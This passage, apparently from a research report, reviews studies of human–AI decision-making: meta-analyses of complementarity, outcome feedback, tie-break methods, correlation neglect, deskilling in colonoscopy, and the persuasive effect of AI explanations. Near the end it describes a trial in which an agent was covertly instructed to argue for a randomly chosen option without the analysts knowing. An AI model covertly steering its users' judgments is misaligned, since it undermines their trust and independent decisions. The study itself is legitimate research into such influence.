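Most other experiments on shared decisions have found no complementarity on average. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of about 2.3 points.

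| People with AI, compared with | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

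Every row except the first is a standardised version of the group's CE. The average individual gain cannot be larger than CE, so a negative result here also means that, on average, people working with the AI scored below the better of their own score alone and the AI's.

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, so the gain in those tasks could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines a person's ideas with routine filling-in that an AI does well, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

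The largest difference was between tasks where people outperformed the AI, which showed gains, and tasks where the AI outperformed people, which showed losses. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If the pattern holds, more tasks will move from the first group to the second as AI improves.

Few of these experiments used generative AI, and the average effect may have been changing towards the end of the period they cover. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

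Newer experiments, however, have not produced a better average. In their 2026 synthesis on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found a shortfall of *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) across 54 experiments. Without the eight most unusual experiments, it was −0.20, still clearly below zero. Complementarity was higher where people and the AI handled different parts of a task, which only three experiments in the 2024 collection had tried. This finding was exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

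AI agents carried out the 2026 synthesis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. A model from another developer then rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were similarly small, so some errors probably remain.

### Feedback and learning

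People may have done badly in the older experiments partly because they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* by reanalyzing all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

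In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in one session, without practice or *outcome feedback* (nobody told them the correct answer after each decision). Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, someone judging whether hotel reviews are genuine can learn, for example, that the AI often mistakes enthusiastic guests for paid reviewers. Without it, they may learn nothing about the AI's weaknesses during the experiment.

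Berger and colleagues estimated a *g* of +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. They put the difference at 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence for an overall benefit is tentative.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its recommendations. With explanations, *g* was +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) when people got feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) when they didn't. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn which explanations to trust.

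None of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or go without it, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results because they used different tasks or AI systems. Berger and colleagues tried to account for this by adding to their analysis, one at a time, the features Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The direction of the result never changed, but they still describe their findings as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

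Most of the papers reported only average performance over a whole session, which includes the early decisions people made before they had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found decision-by-decision data for three studies. In those studies, people gradually came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, but only when the task gave them useful signs of when to trust it.

### Why the ordering game had a better result

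The published margins of error suggest that scores within each mode of the ordering game had a standard deviation of roughly 0.08 to 0.10. A CE of 0.05 therefore equals a *g* of about +0.5 or +0.6, compared with pooled averages of −0.23 and −0.35.

Results vary greatly between experiments. Berger and colleagues' model of the 370 older comparisons estimates that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so many individual experiments should have gains as large as this one, even though the average is a loss.

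It may also have helped that people and the model were almost equally good at the game and made partly different mistakes. People are more likely to worsen the results of an AI that is much better than they are, as in the fake-review experiment, where the AI led by 18 percentage points. With a stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash, the team would also have needed a higher score to show complementarity.

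A manager choosing an order quantity can also compromise with the model, whereas someone deciding whether a review is fake can only agree or disagree with the AI. Suppose customers will want 100 swimsuits, the model recommends 130 and the manager guesses 80. An order of 105, halfway between the two, is closer to demand than either. Berger and colleagues note that complementarity is well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgements, and a manager who averages the two numbers is doing something similar.

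Finally, players saw every week how many units customers had wanted, even when the shop ran out, so they could compare the model's last recommendation and its reasons with what had happened. Reasoning mode therefore combined explanations with feedback, as the more successful older experiments did.

The results for the three products fit this explanation. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is late or noisy. Players could see the effect of a swimsuit order in the same week, and swimsuits had the largest individual gains. With blazers and trousers, delays and lost orders made the effects harder to see. However, the products differed in demand and in how well the model handled them, and every player received feedback, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from learning.

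## When the AI recommends and the person decides

In recommendation mode, a person can match the AI by accepting everything it recommends. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong recommendation puts the person one correct answer ahead of the AI, and rejecting a right one puts them one behind. They therefore beat the AI only if they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, and finish below it if they reject more right ones.

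Overriding an AI can easily lower accuracy when the AI is good. If an AI is right nine times in ten, someone who rejects its recommendations at random will reject nine right ones for every wrong one. To break even, they would have to be nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one.

### What people do when they disagree with the AI

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. It is a separate project from the reanalysis of feedback. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, and endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) classified growths on video. Other participants judged reviews, news headlines and possible deepfakes, or predicted whether an offender would be rearrested. Across the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

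The person's own answer differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. The AI alone was right in 21% of all cases, and the person alone was right in 13%. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it alone was right, but kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they alone were right.

People kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was right, but they also kept it 66% of the time when it was wrong. This suggests that they mostly stuck to what they already thought. In every 100 cases, they disagreed with the AI in 34 and ended up right in about 17.5 of those. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have been right in 21.

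These rates are partly estimates, because in four of the ten datasets Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds by comparing a group that saw the AI's advice with one that didn't. In the other six, the same people judged each case with and without the AI.

People can also trust AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of doctors in which wrong advice did more damage. Radiologists reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and wrong advice still misled doctors trained in how AI works. Under-reliance was the larger problem on average in the ten datasets, but an organisation can't assume that its own staff also rely on AI too little.

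### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a method in which no one sees the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and settles it. This amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, except the second person votes only when their vote can change the result.

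Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A second person is also right 70% of the time. The advised person follows right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, as in the pooled data.

| First person | AI | Share of cases | Right after advice | Right after tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
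| Right | Wrong | 14% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 24% | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 75.4% | 82.6% |

Advice raises the person's accuracy from 70% to about 75%, but the AI alone would reach 80%. The tie-break method reaches about 83% and needs a second person in 38% of cases. To match that with advice alone, the person would have to follow right advice 64% of the time while resisting wrong advice as often as before.

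The tie-break method beat advice in all 10 real datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The second person had to step in for 22% of cases in a task about book reviews and 49% in a task about fake hotel reviews.

However, the errors weren't independent. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time, close to the 70% in the example. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. At these rates, out of 100 cases, the second person would correctly settle about 15 of the 21 disagreements where the AI was right and 6 of the 13 where it was wrong. The total of 21 is the same as always following the AI would give. On average, the method seems to have recovered the accuracy lost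 when the AI gave advice, without adding much beyond the AI alone.

The tie-break method depends on the second person being good at the task. In the hotel-review task, people working alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The method still beat plain advice, but it did worse than three versions of the task in which the AI gave people more help, such as examples or a statement of its accuracy. It did at least as well as advice in the other 13 comparisons of this kind.

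Berger and colleagues also sorted people into thirds by how well they did alone. People did 1 to 3.3 points worse with a tie-breaker from the bottom third than they would have with AI advice, but 5.6 to 17 points better with one from the top third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors review cases first and senior doctors settle the disagreements.

Berger and colleagues calculated the method's results by pairing answers that people had already given alone, rather than by running it live. A real tie-breaker would know that the case had caused a disagreement and might try to guess which answer was the AI's. The method also takes more staff time than advice does, so an organisation would need to compare it with other uses of that time.

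### Willingness to follow advice and ability to judge it

Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, to separate two reasons why people who receive advice do badly. People may be too reluctant or too eager to follow advice in general, or they may be unable to tell right advice from wrong.

The theory starts with two rates, both measured when the person and the AI disagree. The *hit rate* is how often the person follows right advice, and the *false alarm rate* is how often they follow wrong advice. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

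discrimination *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

bias *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)].

A *d′* of zero means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A positive *c* means they tend to reject advice, and a negative *c* means they tend to accept it.

The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63, so people were reluctant to follow advice and only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. The next table uses the 70% accurate person and the 80% accurate AI from the earlier example. It keeps *d′* at 0.43 and varies only the person's willingness to follow advice.

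| Willingness to follow | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant, as in the pooled data | 34% | 20% | 75.4% |
| Neutral (*c* = 0) | 58% | 42% | 78.2% |
| Best possible (*c* = −1.26) | 93% | 85% | 80.4% |
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |

Greater willingness to accept the AI's recommendations can add up to 5 points, but even the best result, which comes from accepting nearly all of them, is less than half a point above the AI's own. Encouraging people to trust a good AI can bring them up to its level, but to do much better than the AI, they need to discriminate better between its correct and incorrect recommendations. With a *d′* of 1.05 and no bias, for example, this person would reach 82.6%, the same as the tie-break method.

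The task determines whether people's willingness to follow the AI or their ability to tell its good advice from bad matters more. In the hotel-review task, people would have matched or beaten the tie-break method by following the AI more. In the book-review task, people working alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their willingness to follow the AI was already close to neutral, so they would have needed to get much better at telling good advice from bad to match or beat the tie-break method. The model correctly predicted whether advice or tie-breaking would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

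Berger and colleagues emphasise poor discrimination as the reason advice falls short, but the pooled figures suggest that willingness to follow the AI plays a larger part. The tie-breakers agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. That gives a *d′* of about 0.48, barely above the advised people's 0.43. Their main advantage was that they agreed with the AI more often. However, averages over ten such different tasks can hide large differences between them, and people who were weak at a task were no more willing to follow the AI than people who were strong at it, even though the weaker people had more to gain.

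### Counting the same evidence twice

When the AI gives a recommendation without reasons, the person doesn't see what evidence it rests on. The person may have already taken some of that evidence into account.

Suppose a patient is as likely to have pneumonia as not. An X-ray shows a shadow that is three times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The doctor then listens to the patient's chest and hears clear breathing, which is five times as likely without pneumonia as with it. Under Bayes' rule, the doctor multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by each ratio: 1 × 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. Odds of 0.6 to 1 are a 38% chance of pneumonia, so the doctor decides against that diagnosis.

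An AI that has seen only the X-ray now recommends treating the patient for pneumonia. The recommendation adds no information, because the doctor has already used the X-ray. But if the doctor takes it as an independent opinion and multiplies by 3 again, the odds rise to 1.8 to 1, a 64% chance, and the doctor treats a patient who probably doesn't have the disease.

Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out that, on average, extra information never hurts someone who combines it perfectly with what they already know, since they could always ignore it. But even accurate information can hurt someone who counts it twice.

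One of the researchers behind an experiment with radiologists told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall. The researcher said they also mistakenly treated its assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same chest X-ray. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its assessment made the radiologists less accurate.

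Amin and colleagues, a group of six that includes Asuman Ozdaglar of MIT, published a fuller model in November 2026, with Dingwen Kong as first author. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat a person's evidence and an AI's evidence as two collections of clues. Take a doctor with ten equally informative clues who is right 76% of the time alone. The AI uses some of the same ten clues and no others, and the doctor counts its opinion as fresh evidence. The model then gives these results:

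| Clues the AI uses | AI alone | Doctor who double-counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 58.8% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 74.8% |
| 6 | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

Increasing the number of clues the AI uses from one to three makes the AI more accurate but the doctor less accurate. The doctor counts those three clues twice, which gives them too much weight, so the other seven offset their errors less well. When the AI uses all ten clues, each one counts twice and their relative weights are right again. The loss never exceeds about 1.3 points in this example, so double-counting alone would not explain a large shortfall. The loss would be larger if the doctor gave the AI's opinion more weight than their own.

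A real AI usually has some new clues as well. Kong and colleagues write *λ* for the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and *β* for the person's trust, where *β* = 1 means giving the AI's evidence its full weight. If the person ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI makes them less accurate whenever

*λ* > 1 − *β*/2.

At full trust, this happens when the person already has more than half of the AI's clues. At half trust, it happens only when they have more than three-quarters. Distrust therefore protects people from an AI that mostly repeats what they know, but it also leads them to underuse new evidence from a more useful one.

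If the 76% accurate doctor trusts the AI fully and the overlap is 90%, the two do better together than either does alone only when the AI's own accuracy is between about 74% and 77%. Below that range the doctor does better alone, and above it the AI does. With a 50% overlap, any AI up to about 82% accurate helps. Developers could therefore make an assistant more useful without making it more accurate, by training it on what people tend to miss.

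### Too little weight on a strong model

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, an experiment in which people recruited online answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. They analysed a subset of 2,199 answers from 315 people. Each person answered alone, stated their confidence, saw an AI's response and then gave a final answer. They could read the full response, so the setup was closer to reasoning mode than a bare recommendation would be.

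People's accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. People who saw responses from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 85.1%, while the model alone scored 88.4%. People with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for the model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved (95% interval 0.246 to 0.322). If a model is right 95% of the time on a question, the odds in favour of its answer are 19 to 1. Someone who gives this evidence 0.285 of its proper weight treats the odds as about 2.3 to 1, as though the model were right only 70% of the time.

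Double-counting was not the main problem here. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far below the level at which a weak AI does harm. The data also show that people didn't ignore the overlap completely, but not how well they allowed for it.

Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for resolving disagreements between the person and the AI, to estimate how much accuracy would improve if people better judged when to trust the AI. The rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the model's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants, who could read what the model had written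 and spot some of its mistakes.

People may lose more in this way as models improve. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76%, those without scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors chose what to ask the model, so they may not always have seen its best answer.

### What happens on the next move

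All these results concern single decisions. When one decision leads to another, a good recommendation now can affect how well the person does later.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, tested two kinds of AI help with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to 36 players with official master titles. Chess suits the question because programs play it far better than people and can measure how good each move is. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

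Players who saw the best move improved most at the critical moment, but over the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who saw only a warning improved less at the critical moment, because they still had to find a good move themselves, but they played better in the moves that followed. Over the whole game, both kinds of help were better than none.

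Poulidis and colleagues think that players who are handed a move put in less effort and lose their train of thought. The move itself could also be the problem, because the best move for a computer may lead to a position that only a computer can play well. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues argue in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that recommending the best move assumes the best follow-up, which a person may not manage. A warning is a good remedy if the cause is lost concentration, but if the cause is the position, the AI could instead recommend a slightly weaker move that the player knows how to continue.

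Whether to give a warning or a recommendation also depends on the person's skill. Among expert players, a warning that a moment mattered gave more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move. Weaker players gained less from warnings, since a warning doesn't help much if you can't work out what to do. Similarly, a shop could flag an unusual week to an experienced manager but give a new manager a recommended number.

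### Skill loss among doctors

The effect in chess appeared within a single game. Over months, people who often work with an AI might lose some of the skill they need to decide without it or notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides how to respond.

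*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

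The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but advanced ones are so rare that a decline could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. Patients in the later period were somewhat younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also notes that the team did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

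Two later studies found no such loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some done with AI and some without. In the colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no clear change.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

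| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no sign that they had learned anything lasting from it.

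To reconcile their result with the Polish one, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might be a habit that fades, since the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The habit might be looking around less. In an earlier eye-tracking study, people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when an AI was marking the screen. However, the doctors in Okumura and colleagues' study were also using AI in some procedures, and their unassisted detection didn't fall. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of practice may have hidden a loss.

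The Norwegian measure could also have missed a decline limited to growths under 5 mm. Sánchez classes the Polish result as an early signal that needs testing. This is fair, because the result comes from one before-and-after comparison and the later studies didn't repeat it.

If the loss is real, it also affects how researchers measure the benefit of AI. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that part of this gap exists because doctors who have grown used to AI do worse than usual without it. Zhou considers this hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's unassisted group had used AI before. A hospital that wants to know how its doctors would cope if the system failed should therefore test them without it after they have used it for some time,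 since their scores from before it arrived may be out of date.

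## When the person reads the AI's reasoning before deciding

The doctor counts the same X-ray twice because a bare recommendation leaves out the evidence behind it, which a rationale can show. If the AI recommends treatment for pneumonia because of a shadow on the X-ray, the doctor can see that the recommendation doesn't take the clear breathing into account and gives her no new evidence.

Reading the AI's reasoning can also help a person correct one step and keep the rest. Suppose the shop's model recommends ordering 150 swimsuits, and its reasoning shows that 50 of them are to replace a delivery presumed lost. A manager who knows the delivery is on the van can subtract 50 and order 100. If she saw only the total, she would have to guess how many swimsuits were meant to replace the delivery.

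The case against showing reasons is that a language model writes fluently even when its answer is wrong, so a busy reader may take good writing as a sign of good judgement. A model's rationale may also fail to support its recommendation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to models' moral judgements about images, cites earlier work that found this kind of mismatch in a large share of models' explanations. A careful reader might notice the mismatch, but someone who skims the explanation probably won't.

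To find out which effect is stronger, researchers need to look separately at cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. If people use reasons to check the AI, reasons should increase acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. If reasons only persuade, acceptance of both should rise by about the same amount. On a yes-or-no question, with *q* as the share of cases where the AI is right,

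change in accuracy = *q* × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − *q*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers).

Suppose reading the AI's reasons makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 9 − 1 = 8 points. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, it rises by only 6 − 4 = 2 points. Reasons can therefore improve accuracy even when people don't check them, as long as the AI is accurate enough. If people check the reasons, and this raises acceptance of right answers by 10 points and lowers acceptance of wrong ones by 10, accuracy rises by 10 points with either AI.

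### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *AI Transparency Paradox*, paying 257 medical students to make 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations made the students 4.3 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. This is almost exactly what we would expect if the explanations persuaded the students without helping them tell good advice from bad.

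Khanna and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but the explanations would lower average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 52% of the time. If the AI were right 80% of the time and the effects stayed the same, average accuracy would rise by 0.8 × 4.3 − 0.2 × 4.6, or about 2.5 points. A hospital might still reject the explanations if the AI's errors fell mostly on the patients who had the most to lose.

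The effect of reading an AI's explanation can depend on the reader's expertise. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes an experiment in which primary care clinicians and people without medical training diagnosed skin diseases from images. AI help made the untrained group more accurate, but largely because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Vague explanations give a reader less to check, so this preference suggests that they weren't checking. The clinicians recognised more of the AI's mistakes and did best when they saw its prediction without any explanation.

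A model's arguments can change people's minds even on everyday questions that take no training to answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to common-sense questions. The ratings shifted when people read a model's argument for an answer, against it, or both. The answer stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the argument better than most. However, it measured plausibility ratings rather than decisions, and changing a rating after reading a good argument can be sensible.

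*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the AI's reasons did help people catch its errors. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, a reasoning test for American law school applicants, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% |
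| Language model's explanation | 72.5% |
| AI alone, no person | 60.0% |

People who read the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were higher than with any other kind of support, and this was the only group to beat the AI alone.

The participants still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. The published test statistics also imply that only about 80 to 90 people took part, divided among four groups, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger than 24 points. But the result shows that a model's written reasons can help readers check an answer as well as persuade them. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text.

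### Screening health projects

A judgement about a new idea is harder to check in this way, because nobody yet knows whether the idea will work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied such judgements in a real competition. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs yearly challenges for projects with a social purpose. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether each of 48 health projects should advance to the next round.

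Lane and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, recommend passing or failing each project. They randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, a recommendation without reasons, and a recommendation with written reasons. The ordering game did not compare recommendations with and without reasons.

In the 2025 paper, people made better decisions with an AI recommendation than with no AI, whether or not the recommendation came with reasons. Adding reasons made people more likely to follow the AI but did not further improve their decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper, which found that recommendations without reasons improve decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance". Both versions found that reasons added nothing to decision quality,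 but they differ on whether a recommendation with reasons is better than no AI, so that question is less settled.

The newer version also reports that evaluators who read GPT-4's reasons made fewer "productive overrides", its term for rejecting a wrong recommendation. According to Wright, the effect was strongest when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a project. Evaluators who read its reasons followed these recommendations more often, and turned down substantially more projects that an expert panel would have kept.

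The technology agency Okoone reports some figures from the newer version in its article *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Evaluators who saw no recommendation agreed with GPT-4 in 54% of cases, compared with roughly 75% for those who saw one, with or without reasons. Seeing a recommendation therefore changed at least 21 decisions in every 100, nearly half of the 46 where the evaluator would otherwise have disagreed. Since overall agreement was similar with and without reasons, the damage from giving reasons seems to have come mainly from which recommendations people accepted.

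*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, suggests why. Lane and colleagues separated objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. On objective criteria, giving reasons made no clear difference to how often people followed the AI. On subjective criteria, people followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those without. This pattern held for both the 72 experts and the 156 other evaluators, so experience in the field did not protect people here, although it seems to have protected the clinicians looking at skin images.

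Lane and colleagues also tracked evaluators' mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail a project on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen the AI's reasons. Reasons about facts may have given them something to investigate. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to click more, so evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may have looked harder for evidence against it.

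These results have two limitations. The measure of a good decision was the opinion of four experts, not whether the projects later succeeded. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the models of 2026. If a newer model made fewer wrong recommendations, the same amount of persuasion would do less damage.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

Reading the AI's reasons changed the quality of evaluators' decisions and the kind of mistakes they made. The evaluators advanced fewer weak projects but rejected more good ones. A single accuracy score can hide this change. An evaluator who screens 100 projects is right about 80 if they wrongly advance 15 and wrongly reject 5. An evaluator who wrongly advances 5 and wrongly rejects 15 is also right about 80, but the competition loses 10 more good projects.

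In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for this kind of change in an online experiment with 290 participants. Each person saw puzzles made of 16 words and said whether a theme, such as types of cheese, was present. Some words were deliberately misleading. Participants did 10 practice puzzles with feedback, then 10 without it. The AI's advice came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time.

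Some participants received a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. Another group had *hypothesis-driven* support, in which they formed their own view of whether the theme was there, then tested it by exploring the evidence and its uncertainty. The system gave this group no recommendation. A control group worked without AI.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. To compare the types of error they made, Benk and Miller used the bias measure *c* from signal detection theory, which here describes how much evidence people needed before saying a theme was present. A lower value means a person misses fewer real themes but reports more that aren't there.

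| Support | Evidence threshold *c*, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Recommendations lowered the threshold, most of all in the group that also read explanations. That group and the recommendation-only group lowered their thresholds further between practice and the main test, while the group with hypothesis-driven support did not. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at spotting themes, but their knowledge had no effect on their thresholds. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, although their participants were members of the public who varied in how much they knew about the puzzles, not professionals at work.

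Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". Whether it is harmful depends on how cautious people are to begin with and how serious each kind of error is. Participants without AI were very cautious, with an estimated threshold of 1.16, where 0 is neutral, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. That could be an improvement for a doctor who must avoid missing a disease. It could be dangerous in Benk and Miller's opening example, in which a forensic analyst searches thousands of files for a suspect and a false match could lead to an innocent person being accused.

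Hypothesis-driven support kept people's standards of evidence close to what they were without AI, but it took more time. Participants spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. An organisation would need a good reason to pay for two-thirds more staff time when accuracy stays about the same, though avoiding a particular kind of error could be one.

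### When neither option is wrong

Some decisions have no wrong answer to catch. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial involving such a decision. Fifty professionals who specialise in working out cause and effect from data each used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then had to recommend expanding or ending the programme. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

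Each analyst faced four choices of method, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes one of these choices, which was whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. The first measure suits someone who thinks land is scarce, and the second suits someone who thinks money is.

For each of these choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for the chosen option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent was not allowed to falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

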